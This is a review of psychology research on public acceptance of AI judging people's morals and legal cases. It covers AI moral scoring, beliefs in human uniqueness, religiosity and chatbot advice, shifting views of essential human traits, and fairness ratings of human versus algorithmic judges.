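People who expected AI to measure a trait well also found it more acceptable for AI to measure that trait. Each additional point of expected quality was associated with 0.31 points higher acceptability, and with 0.47 points higher when the researchers repeated the exercise with 506 Americans in their last study. The two ratings were correlated for every trait, with correlations from 0.48 for humility to 0.65 for bravery.

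This is only a correlation, and a general dislike of AI could explain both ratings. Perceived accuracy can't fully explain acceptability either. Participants thought AI would measure negative and positive moral traits equally well (2.70 for both), yet found scoring the negative ones less acceptable. Purcell and Bonnefon suspect that wording matters and wonder whether people would object less if AI scored "antiracism" instead of racism. Another possible reason is that being falsely labeled racist harms a person more than being scored too low on generosity.

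People object to AI measuring moral traits only slightly more often than other traits. If 35% object to AI measuring traits like leadership and extraversion, many of the 40% who object to it measuring moral traits may not want a machine going through their digital lives, whatever trait it measures.

### How unusual people think they are

The second step was to check whether people overestimate how unusual their morals are. To find out how common different moral outlooks are, Purcell and Bonnefon used data from Your Morals, a research project in which 131,015 Americans had answered 30 questions about their moral preferences. The researchers scored each respondent as above or below the median on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. This gives 16 possible profiles, and the data show what share of respondents has each one.

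Participants in studies 2a and 2b (495 and 496 Americans) answered the same questions and learned their own profile. They then saw a chart with 16 unlabeled bars, whose heights were the true shares, and each picked the bar they thought was theirs.

Take an invented participant, Maria, who scores high on care and fairness and low on loyalty and authority. Suppose 13% of respondents share that profile, and Maria picks a bar at 4%. Her error is

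true share − guessed share = 13 − 4 = 9 percentage points.

She thinks 4 in 100 people see right and wrong as she does, but 13 do, so her view is about three times as common as she believes.

In study 2a, 88% of participants guessed too low, and very few thought that their profile was among the most common. Participants in study 2b were offered a bonus for correct guesses, and the result was similar. For conservative women with a college degree, the baseline group in the researchers' statistical model, the estimated gap was 2.08 points in study 2a and 5.17 in study 2b.

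Some of that gap is an artefact of the method, because people who picked a bar at random would also guess too low on average. Suppose four profiles have 13% of people each and the other twelve have 4% each. A random pick gives an average guess of 100 ÷ 16 = 6.25%. But 52% of people have one of the common profiles, so the average person's true share is

(0.52 × 13) + (0.48 × 4) ≈ 8.7%.

That leaves a gap of about 2.4 points even if no one feels special. Most people fall under the minority of bars that are tall.

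The 88% is harder to explain this way. In the same example, if the bars all differed slightly in height, random picking would lead only about 60% of people to guess too low. The true shares will differ from these invented ones, but people probably do overestimate their peculiarity, by less than the averages suggest. Purcell and Bonnefon did not compare the guesses with random ones.

The article reports that liberals overestimated their peculiarity more than others in study 2b and suggests that attitudes to moral scoring could polarize as a result. But in the regression table in the 2022 supplement, the liberals' gap is 1.70 points smaller than the conservatives', which contradicts the reported finding.

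### From a rare profile to a bad score

In Study 3, 506 Americans answered four questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about whether AI would do better with typical or unique moral profiles. Their answers averaged 17 points from the midpoint, toward AI having trouble with unique profiles. They also rated from 0 to 100 how good AI would be at measuring their own profile.

As Purcell and Bonnefon had predicted, people who expected AI to struggle more with unique profiles expected a worse reading of themselves. The slope was −0.13, though, and that is small. For a person with the average belief it means

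17 × 0.13 ≈ 2 points out of 100.

Someone at the end of the scale, 50 points from the middle, would expect a reading only 6.5 points worse. The researchers noticed that the link seemed to exist only among people who thought AI did worse with unique profiles, and in that group the slope was −0.18, which still comes to 9 points at most. Noise in answers to single questions flattens slopes, so the real link may be stronger. The test behind the 17-point result has about 5,060 observations from 506 people, which suggests that each person was counted ten times, once per trait. The 17-point result would easily survive a correction, but the evidence for the slope would be weaker than it looks if the same duplicated data went into it.

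No participant was asked about every step of the argument, which is a bigger problem for the conclusion that people "resist for this reason." Studies 2a and 2b measured how rare people think they are but never mentioned AI. Study 3 asked about AI and rare profiles, but not how rare participants thought their own profiles were. The theory predicts that the strongest opponents will be people who believe both that they are rare and that AI fails with rare people, but no study tested this. The closest evidence is the finding in medicine that people who feel more unique resist AI more.

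People may well be right, too, that AI does worse with unusual people, since a system that learns from data has fewer examples of them. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) argues that data-driven medicine can systematically disregard a patient's psychological makeup and preferences, though it grants that this tendency is older than AI. If people are mistaken, it is about how unusual they themselves are.

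### A different kind of uniqueness

The objection that a machine has no feelings concerns the judge, while uniqueness neglect concerns the person judged. Maria could expect the scorer to misread her because so few people are like her, whether she thinks it has a rich mind or none at all. Making the machine seem warmer should therefore do little to address this objection, but making it seem to know her personally should do more, as the medical studies found.

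Uniqueness neglect is about how one person differs from other people, so it is not quite a human-uniqueness belief, which is about how people differ from machines. It becomes one only if Maria also thinks that a human judge would see what the machine misses and that no machine could learn to see it. Patients tend to combine the two objections. In the interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 transplant patients worried that AI could not replicate human empathy and individualized care.

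People who believe they are exceptional also doubt that AI can score them accurately, which makes this belief hard to separate from the most ordinary rival explanation. But better average results might not remove their doubt. Even if they are told that a scorer is right about 95% of the population, they can still expect to be in the other 5%. Purcell and Bonnefon expect that perceived accuracy will improve with time but that the wish to be different will remain.

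### Would a human stranger do better?

If a stranger read ten years of your posts and gave you 62 out of 100 for integrity, you would probably feel misjudged by them too. If people expect a human scorer to miss their peculiarities as badly as an AI would, these results reflect attitudes to being scored and are little evidence of attitudes to AI in particular.

The four studies cannot settle this, since none asked about a human scorer. Purcell and Bonnefon acknowledge this limitation and explain that moral scoring by AI matters mostly at scales too large for humans. That is reasonable for studying whether the public will accept the technology, but testing the folk theory requires a comparison with human scorers.

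Among experiments that do include a human comparison, the closest to this case are in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), which studied people monitored and evaluated by either a human or an algorithm. The four experiments had between 107 and 814 participants, who recalled being watched, came up with ideas while under surveillance, or imagined working in a call centre. Under the algorithm, people criticized the surveillance more and produced worse work, and in three of the experiments they felt they had less autonomy. They minded less when they understood the purpose as helping them develop. So people do object more to being watched and rated by a machine, but they report a loss of autonomy, which need not involve feeling misread.

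*Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (Oliveira, Brands and colleagues, 2024) suggests that beliefs about the judge matter as well. Across three studies, 200 participants read short written impressions of people's behaviour and estimated how likely it was that an AI had written each one. They tended to think AI was more likely to have written the impressions about competence than those about morality. The impressions described other people, so the participants' sense of their own uniqueness can't explain this. The evidence is thin because two of the studies had only 20 and 40 participants, drawn from the social circles of students on the team, and in the largest, with 140, the difference appeared only for positive behaviour.

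People may also trust human judges of character more than they should because they imagine they know how humans judge it. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran experiments with 2,699 participants and found that people resist medical AI partly because they wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide.

An experiment with four versions could separate these possibilities by varying whether the scorer is an AI or a human stranger and whether the person scored is the participant or somebody else. If uniqueness neglect is at work, people should prefer the human for their own score and care much less which one scores somebody else. A preference for the human in both cases would suggest that they think machines lack something needed to judge character. If they dislike both scorers equally, they object to the scoring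 itself.

### Outside the abstract scenario

Participants rated AI moral scoring in general, without learning who would see the score or what would depend on it. Purcell and Bonnefon left this open because nobody could predict which use would spread first. But a score that someone chooses to show on a dating profile is very different from one that an employer buys, and a job applicant who expects a prejudiced recruiter might welcome AI scoring. The studies also use "morals" broadly. Studies 2a and 2b measured values, such as how much loyalty matters to a person, while the first study asked about traits such as integrity and bravery, so the results may not be comparable if people think their values are rare but don't think their honesty is hard to measure.

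No direct replication of the four studies seems to have appeared. Broader evidence since then supports the general idea that people want a human for tasks they feel call for individual treatment. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, of more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for personalization. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than humans and personalization seemed unnecessary. Because the personalization ratings came from coders, not participants, the result shows which tasks people want humans for, but not whether this is because people see themselves as unique.

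A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found an average aversion to AI of Cohen's *d* = −0.21 across 76,142 people, far smaller than the gaps in the parole and drone stories. They think this aversion changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Better scores may still not make moral scoring welcome. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) found that five perceived moral qualities predict which uses of AI people accept, both in private life and in organizations, and that weighing risks against benefits does not account for their judgements.

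## Belief in human uniqueness and religious belief as predictors

Someone who gives CompNet a 1 out of 5 for feeling may think that no machine will ever feel, or only that CompNet doesn't. Only the first is a human-uniqueness belief, and ratings of particular machines don't show which one a person holds. A more direct method is to ask people what machines could be like, give each person a score, and check whether it predicts their reactions to machines. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024) built a questionnaire for this purpose in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*.

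### What the scale measures

The scale began with six statements about robots, all opening with "Even if ultrasophisticated". People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The table gives average agreement in the first two studies.

| However sophisticated, a robot will... | Study 1 (204 people) | Study 2 (330 people) |
|---|---|---|
| never be considered a human being | 6.58 | 5.80 |
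| never feel the same emotions as a human | 5.88 | 5.33 |
| always be a mechanical imitation of a human | 5.78 | 5.44 |
| never have consciousness | 5.25 | 4.99 |
| never have morality | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| never use language as a human does | 4.48 | 4.26 |

Because its statements use the words "never" and "always", the scale measures belief in the second step of the folk argument, that machines cannot gain the faculty. It does not measure belief in the first step, that judging requires the faculty, so a person could fully agree with all six statements and still accept a robot as a judge.

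Participants were more confident that robots will never share human emotions than that robots will never have morality, the item closest to a judge's conscience. That fits Myers and Everett's finding that people expect a more intelligent AI to care more about others. Participants disagreed most about language. The journal received the manuscript in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, so most participants had probably never talked to a fluent chatbot.

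### Traits that separate us from animals and from machines

The scale draws on the psychologist Nick Haslam's proposal that people have two ideas of what makes someone human. "Uniquely human" traits, such as reason, self-control, civility and morality, separate people from animals, and people think of them as learned. "Human nature" traits, such as emotion, warmth and openness, separate people from machines, and people think of them as inborn and common to all cultures.

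The names are confusing, because "uniquely human" traits distinguish humans only from animals. The human-uniqueness belief compares humans with machines and is mostly about the human-nature traits. Giger and colleagues cite a study in which Australians, Chinese and Italians all attributed few human-nature traits to robots.

A judge seems to need both kinds of faculty. The distinction is close to the one Gray, Gray and Wegner draw between agency and experience. Like Haslam, they group morality with thinking and self-control.

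The scale mixes the two kinds by covering both emotion and morality. But in study 1, a single underlying score accounted for 53% of the variation in the six answers, so people who denied robots emotion also tended to deny them morality and language. People may have one general view of whether machines can be like us, rather than a separate view of each faculty. If so, we can't tell from a high score which faculty someone finds lacking in an AI judge.

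### How scores went with attitudes to robots

Giger and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, mostly volunteers who received the survey by email or social media and passed it on to friends. Many were students, and women outnumbered men in every study. After the second study, the researchers dropped the first statement, which overlapped with others, and later studies used the remaining five. Average scores stayed between 5.0 and 5.5, well above the midpoint of 4.

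The other studies correlated the scores with other measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. In study 3, with 187 people, higher scores went with less favourable attitudes to robots with human traits (−0.50) and to interacting with robots (−0.34). The belief therefore predicts both attitudes, but accounts for only 25% and 12% of the variation in them.

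Study 4 best separates the belief from doubts about ability. A hundred people filled in the scale and then watched a video of either Snackbot, a wheeled robot that carries a tray, or Actroid, a lifelike android. Those with higher scores rated the robot as less warm (a correlation of −0.34) and slightly less competent (−0.19). The article's discussion lists the link with competence among the findings, but it was not statistically significant. Believers in human uniqueness may therefore see robots as cold without seeing them as incompetent, but the two correlations are too close to be sure they differ in a sample of only 100.

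The last three studies were small as well. In study 5, high scorers reported more fear, disgust and similar feelings after watching the android (0.49) but not reliably after watching Snackbot (0.15). With 30 viewers per video, the difference between the two results could easily be chance. In study 6, people who said they often try to see things from others' point of view tended to score higher (0.31). Giger and colleagues suggest that such people use their own minds as a model for other minds, which doesn't work for a robot. Among the 63 participants in study 7, those with higher scores tended to think that developing robots with human features was less useful (−0.36), less ethical (−0.39) and more dangerous (0.28).

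Participants in the seven studies were not asked to consider a robot as a judge, an examiner or any other decision-maker. Giger and colleagues expect high scorers to be reluctant to let robots do jobs that involve emotion, which would include some judging, but this is untested.

### Religious people and moral advice from chatbots

If people reject machine judges because machines lack something only humans have, religious people should be among the most resistant. Many believe that God gave humans a soul, and a machine presumably has none. Giger and colleagues made a similar prediction. Religious participants in study 3 did score higher on the scale, but the correlation was only 0.18.

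They were also cooler towards robots, though the belief explains little of that. If religion affected attitudes to robots only through this belief, its correlation with attitudes to interacting with robots should be about

0.18 × (−0.34) ≈ −0.06.

The actual figure was −0.28. For robots with human traits, the same calculation gives −0.09, but the actual figure was −0.20. Something else about religious participants, perhaps their age or their interest in technology, must account for most of the difference.

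Religious institutions have been wary of AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) cites a Vatican warning against putting artefacts in God's place and Pope Leo XIV's warning against relying on AI as an oracle. It also describes an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash.

Zheng and colleagues nonetheless predicted that more religious people would be more open to moral advice from AI. They tested this in two preregistered surveys of Americans, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September, balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. More than half were Christian, and about a quarter were agnostic or atheist. Participants reported how religious they were and how often they prayed and attended services. They also rated how often they asked an AI chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (never) to 7 (once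 a day or more).

The prediction held in both surveys. How religious people called themselves correlated with asking chatbots for moral advice at 0.21 in the first and 0.27 in the second. For prayer and attendance the figures were 0.31 and 0.33. After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.30 more points of advice-seeking. Between someone who never prays or attends services and someone who does both daily, the expected difference is

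6 × 0.30 = 1.8 points

on the 7-point scale.

Zheng and colleagues considered several reasons for the link. Religious people may be used to asking others for moral guidance. Religion may encourage humility, or the belief that moral truths are objective, which would make it matter less who conveys them. Chatbots may also resemble a deity in being always available, bodiless and apparently all-knowing, and people who sense minds in unseen things may sense one in a chatbot.

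In the mediation analysis, a general habit of seeking moral advice explained the largest share of the link. Religious participants sought more moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this accounted for about 70% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority accounted for a little over a fifth in both. Belief in objective morality explained almost nothing. Religious participants also saw chatbots as somewhat more human-like, but this explained no significant part of the link once the analysis included the other factors. People who saw chatbots as human-like also tended to see them as authorities, so those two factors are hard to separate.

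The survey method may exaggerate the role of habit. Participants reported their prayer, use of chatbots and use of the 13 other sources on the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Some people tend to choose high answers whatever the question, which would make all three measures rise together. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, religious people might under-report asking a chatbot if they think their community would disapprove, which would hide part of the link.

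The surveys didn't measure whether participants believed in a soul or thought a machine could have one, so they test the prediction about souls only indirectly. A daily churchgoer can be certain that ChatGPT has no soul and still ask it whether to forgive a brother. Similarly, Bigman and Gray's participants mostly accepted HealthComp as an adviser but rejected it as the decision-maker. The surveys do count against the idea that religious people keep machines out of moral questions altogether.

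### Conservatism, a predictor that may have reversed

Earlier work also pointed to politics as a predictor. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that more conservative Americans were less comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases and driving cars. The links were weak (standardized slopes of −0.13 and −0.19) and seemed to be mediated by perceived risk. In a second study, 417 people rated their trust in AI for 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted it slightly less for consequential tasks, a group that included predicting whether offenders will reoffend, but not for tasks such as recommending music. Two attempts to make conservatives more favorable to AI with arguments from purity, tradition or loyalty failed.

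Since then, the parties' attitudes to AI have moved in opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their figure fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. By September 2026 Democrats were clearly the more worried party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

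The Washington Times (2026) reports the same partisan split in opinions of AI companies, which the two parties viewed about equally in 2024, and notes that the shift came with a new administration that favours AI. People may be taking cues from their party, or judging AI by who runs the companies and the government. Neither explanation has much to do with beliefs about what machines lack.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiments, so it is unclear whether conservatives still trust AI less with consequential tasks. The polls asked about AI's pace, risks and makers, not whether respondents would let it diagnose them. But if perceived risk was the reason for the 2021 gap, the gap should have shrunk or reversed by now. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment,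 and 30% were comfortable. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, so conservatism is a poor explanation for that wish.

### Changing the belief itself

If belief in human uniqueness had been unrelated to attitudes to robots, it would be unlikely to be an important cause of them. But, as with perceived mind, the correlations can't show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. Gender might, since women scored higher than men on the scale (5.17 against 4.62 in study 2), and Castelo and Ward found women less comfortable with medical AI and driverless cars. Three quarters of the participants in study 3 were women, and its correlations aren't adjusted for gender.

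Giger and colleagues regard the belief as changeable and suggest that employers could use training to weaken it in people who will work with robots, but they did not try to change it. An experiment could randomly assign people to read either an argument that only living things can have a conscience or an equally long argument that a machine could have one. Participants would complete the scale, to check whether the belief had changed, and then rate an AI or a human as a judge. Unlike Bigman and Gray's emotional voice recording, which changed what people heard about one machine, this experiment would keep the description of the AI judge the same and change only readers' beliefs about what machines can become.

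The pro-machine text might also make AI seem more accurate or more likeable, so the story would have to specify the judge's error rate, its owner and who is responsible for its mistakes. Participants could also rate an AI that marks multiple-choice tests, a task that doesn't require a conscience. If the text raised acceptance of the test-marker as much as of the judge, it would have improved people's opinion of AI in general.

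The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the text shifts the belief by half a standard deviation, which is optimistic for a single essay, and that the belief affects acceptance of an AI judge as strongly as it correlated with attitudes to interacting with robots. Then acceptance should change by

0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17 standard deviations.

By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* requires about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group, which here is about 550. Comparing the two texts would therefore take about 1,100 people, more than in all seven Portuguese studies combined. News of AI progress might shift the belief more than an essay would, since it can change which traits people call essentially human.

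## How news of AI progress changes what people call essentially human

Suppose someone thinks a judge mainly needs logic and a good memory for the law, and AI then turns out to have both. They may accept AI judges, or they may decide that compassion matters most. If people keep revising their list of special faculties like this, acceptance of AI will not depend only on its abilities.

Santoro and Monin, two Stanford psychologists, became interested in this reaction when AlphaGo, a computer program, was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people seemed defensive about these wins and steered the talk towards what AI still couldn't do. The researchers turned to social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. Reason distinguishes humans from animals,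 but people need to point to something else to distinguish themselves from a machine that is good at logic.

### Twenty attributes

Santoro and Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 people. For the first, they listed 20 human attributes and guessed that AI shared ten of them, including using logic and language, implementing rules and remembering things. They guessed that the other ten were distinctive to humans: having culture, beliefs, desires, relationships, a personality and a sense of humour, feeling happiness and love, and being moral and spiritual.

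Two hundred people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each of the 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all of them, even doing computations. But the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so their ratings largely matched the researchers' sorting.

The shared list includes two attributes a judge needs, implementing rules and using logic, and the distinctive list includes a third, being moral. The attributes were sorted into these lists before ChatGPT came out, and people who chat with AI every day may now be less sure that it has no personality or sense of humour.

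### Reading about AI or about trees

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect.

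The researchers had also expected readers of the AI article to give less weight to attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic, but readers gave more weight to love and personality without giving less to logic. The usual phrase for this behaviour, "moving the goalposts", is therefore only partly accurate.

A small change in emphasis would be enough to produce a reliable result. With about 400 people per group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, by the same rule of thumb as before (16 ÷ 0.2² = 400).

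The comparison with trees leaves room for other explanations, and later studies addressed several. Study 3 tested whether thinking of any nonhuman thing as a person, not just AI, draws attention to human qualities. Study 4 tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. In study 5, the researchers dropped the long article and only mentioned that AI was advancing. The distinctive attributes gained importance in each study.

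The Portuguese scale of belief in human uniqueness measures the belief that machines can never have certain attributes, which is different from rating those attributes as essential to being human. A person can think love is central to human life and have no opinion on whether a machine could love. The AI effect therefore changes how much people care about the faculties that the argument against machine judges relies on, but it doesn't directly change either of the argument's premises.

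It is also unclear whether the effect has lasted. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use chatbots routinely still feel threatened by AI advances or will get used to them. Monin told Simmons that the constant news about AI was probably making the effect stronger.

### After reading ChatGPT's answers

*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), which did use ChatGPT, suggests a different conclusion. Participants rated their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human each was, before and after exposure to the chatbot's responses. A summary of the same title by the developmental psychologist pilyoung describes an online survey of 133 people, aged 40 on average, who read ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions.

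Afterwards, participants rated their own capacity to think and feel more highly, but rated both capacities as less unique to humans. The lower rating for feeling is odd, because answering a hard question well is not evidence of feeling. People may have taken fluent writing as a sign that AI can feel as well as think.

This result doesn't contradict the AI effect, since a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them. Breathing, for example, is essential to being human, but other animals breathe too. The two results do have opposite implications for AI judges. People who come to see a faculty as more essential may insist on it more in a judge, while those who come to see it as less uniquely human have less reason to think a machine could never have it.

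The evidence is weak, though, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of reading ChatGPT's answers from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

### Do capable robots threaten people's sense of being distinct?

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the motive Santoro and Monin had suspected. They ran three experiments with 920 people in China. Some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and its Chinese rival Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example.

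Participants then rated seven abilities, such as planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). In the first experiment, with 240 people, the average was 4.65 after the text about capable robots, 5.20 after the text about simple ones, and 5.01 among people who had read nothing. In the second experiment, with 350 people, the average for agency showed a similar drop, from 5.27 to 4.85, while the average for experience barely changed (6.19 and 6.12).

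The second experiment also measured what psychologists call distinctiveness threat, the sense that the boundary between one's own group and another is blurring. It was about a point higher after the text about capable robots, and each extra point went with 0.08 less importance for agency. Threat therefore accounts for

1.01 × 0.08 ≈ 0.08

of the total drop of 0.42, or about a fifth.

To test whether threat was a cause, Xu and colleagues varied it in a third experiment with 330 people. Some read that robots' behaviour is enough to show they have agency like ours, and others read that it is not, because the underlying mechanisms differ. The first text lowered the importance people gave to agency from 4.84 to 4.63. But it also stated that robots have humanlike agency, so the experiment varied people's beliefs about robots along with any threat they felt.

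The rating scale is a bigger problem. Participants rated whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots, so the drop may only reflect a changed view of robots. Somebody who learns that robots can plan might move towards the robot end without thinking planning any less essential for humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no drop for logic or language. Xu and colleagues suggest the findings may also differ because the earlier studies used abilities that people have long credited to machines, such as computing and detecting sounds, while theirs included thought and morality.

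Morality, the ability that matters most for a judge, is one of the distinctive attributes that gained importance in the American research and one of the agency items whose average fell in the Chinese research. Both results are for groups of attributes, so neither shows what happens to morality by itself.

### When machines make people seem less human

Capable machines have changed which traits people value in humans, and Kim and McGill studied whether they also change how much humanity people see in one another. Psychologists distinguish two effects of comparison. In a contrast effect, a judgement moves away from the thing people compare with, and in an assimilation effect it moves towards it. People rate themselves as less athletic after thinking of Michael Jordan, but as more athletic after thinking of a more moderate example, the racing driver Niki Lauda.

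Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found assimilation. In their first study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance rated it as having more of a mind than those who saw it do parkour (3.29 against 2.81 on a 7-point scale). They also gave more support, on average, to three harsh workplace measures (3.04 against 2.64): replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands.

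Study 4 measured the process more directly. Its 280 participants read either that AI was remarkably good at understanding emotions or that it was still poor at it. They then placed AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human).

| What people read | Ordinary person | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is poor with emotions | 83.4 | 26.6 | 56.8 |
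| AI is good with emotions | 77.8 | 40.9 | 36.9 |

The difference shrank by about 20 points because AI rose 14 points and the person fell 6. Participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. Amazon's card was chosen by 65% of those who had read about emotionally skilled AI and 52% of the rest.

In study 3, with 651 people, an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions made participants see people in general as less human, compared with a simple survey program. An AI that made expert medical diagnoses did not have this effect, although participants credited it with more agency than the survey program.

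The effect also reversed when the robot was described as having powers humans clearly lack. In study 2, 451 people watched the robot Atlas dance or do parkour, and some also read that it could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among people who didn't read about these powers, watching the dance rather than the parkour raised dehumanization, the tendency to see people as less than fully human, from 2.99 to 3.32 on a 7-point scale. Among those who did, it lowered dehumanization from 3.16 to 2.83. Kim and McGill argue that a robot with feelings and ordinary abilities seems similar enough to humans to change how people picture them, while a robot with X-ray vision seems so different that humans look more human by comparison. Adjusting for how threatening the robot seemed didn't change the result.

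### When each effect appears

The four sets of studies appear to contradict each other because their participants answered different questions. The table puts Santoro and Monin's shared attributes under "thinking" and their distinctive ones under "feeling", though the match is only approximate.

| Study | What people read about or saw | What they rated | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
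| Santoro and Monin | AI advances or trees | How essential to being human | No change | Up |
| Jacobs and colleagues | ChatGPT's answers | How uniquely human | Down | Down |
| Xu and colleagues | Capable or simple robots | Whether more essential for humans or robots | Down | No change |
| Kim and McGill, study 3 | Emotional AI or a survey program | How much of it people have | Little change | Down |

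Contrast occurs when people think of AI as a rival group or as something with alien powers. Assimilation occurs when a machine seems to have feelings and is otherwise comparable to a person. Today's chatbots could produce either effect, since they can sound sympathetic and also prove theorems that no person has been able to prove.

It is uncertain how easily news coverage changes how much mind people see in a machine. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that short videos presenting chatbots as companions increased the mental capacities people attributed to them. But in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) varied whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors and found no difference in how much mind 529 people saw in the machine.

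### From a revised list to a refused judge

None of these experiments was about judges. For the AI effect to lead people to reject an AI judge, those who come to see feeling and morality as more essential to being human would also have to see them as more necessary for judging. They would then have to count an AI's lack of them against it. Both steps are plausible inferences, but no experiment seems to have tested them together.

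The closest evidence for both comes from art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that people who evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one gave more weight, when rating the human's work, to criteria that apply less to AI. So people do carry a revised list into their evaluations, at least of sculpture. Reviewers on Artnet and in Reddit's art forums also came to value such criteria more after ChatGPT's release. *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when its label said AI had made it, especially if they believed that only humans are creative. But a defendant has more at stake than a gallery visitor, and a better record can outweigh what a machine lacks, as it did for most people who compared HealthComp with the doctor.

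The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes the only experiment here about a role like judging, a survey of more than 11,000 people in several European countries. Respondents who first thought about AI making hiring decisions became more concerned about discrimination by human recruiters. Those who first thought about human discrimination became less concerned about discrimination by AI. News about AI in the courts could therefore remind people that human judges are biased while also making them value human compassion.

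When people explain their objections to legal AI in their own words, some name faculties from the distinctive list. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked respondents to weigh the risks and benefits of AI that gives legal advice or mediates disputes. One wrote that AI "cannot fully grasp the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict", and another worried about losing human judgement "in each specific case". These answers don't show whether the respondents had always thought this or came to think it as AI got better at the law. Others would accept the risks if a human checked the AI's work first.

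## Human judges against AI judges in court experiments

People who say that AI cannot grasp the emotional side of a conflict may be giving the real reason for their reluctance, or only one that sounds respectable. Court experiments can partly distinguish the two by changing how a judge works and seeing whether people's ratings change. The experiments on John Smith, the bank robber whose sentence people rated half a point less fair when an algorithm set it, varied hearings and explanations.

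### Three cases

Chen and colleagues describe three legal matters that require different kinds of decision, and John loses all of them. In the first, an arbitrator decides whether his new $2,500 camera arrived with a smudge on the lens, which is a question of fact. In the second, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and the court must predict whether he would flee or commit further crimes while on bail. In the third, a court sentences him for manslaughter. Only this decision calls for a moral judgement, because it depends on the nature of the crime, John's character and the stress he was under.

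If people reject machine judges for lack of feeling or conscience, the gap should be small for the camera and large for the sentence. These were the average fairness ratings from 1 to 7 (the gaps come from unrounded figures):

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap between human and AI judges grows in the order the folk theory predicts, but the differences among the three cases are small enough that they could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the same gap in every case, which the data don't quite support. With about 550 people per case, the gap for the sentence could plausibly be 0.65 points larger than the gap for the camera, or 0.25 points smaller.

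### What a hearing adds

The gap averaged 0.47 across the three cases. In March 2021, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,086 people for a second experiment that used only the bail case, and the gap was 0.58.

Both experiments also varied two things that make human courts seem fair. In half the stories, John got a hearing. He spoke in person to the human judge, or to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Half the stories described the reasoning as a flowchart that anyone could follow and rerun with different facts, while the others described it as rigorous but too complex to explain simply.

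In the second experiment, a hearing raised the average rating by 0.29 and clear reasoning raised it by 0.30. The next table shows the results for each kind of judge, calculated from the published regression coefficients on the assumption that the two effects can be added together.

| Bail case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing, unclear reasoning | 4.42 | 3.95 | 0.47 |
| Hearing and clear reasoning | 5.12 | 4.43 | 0.69 |

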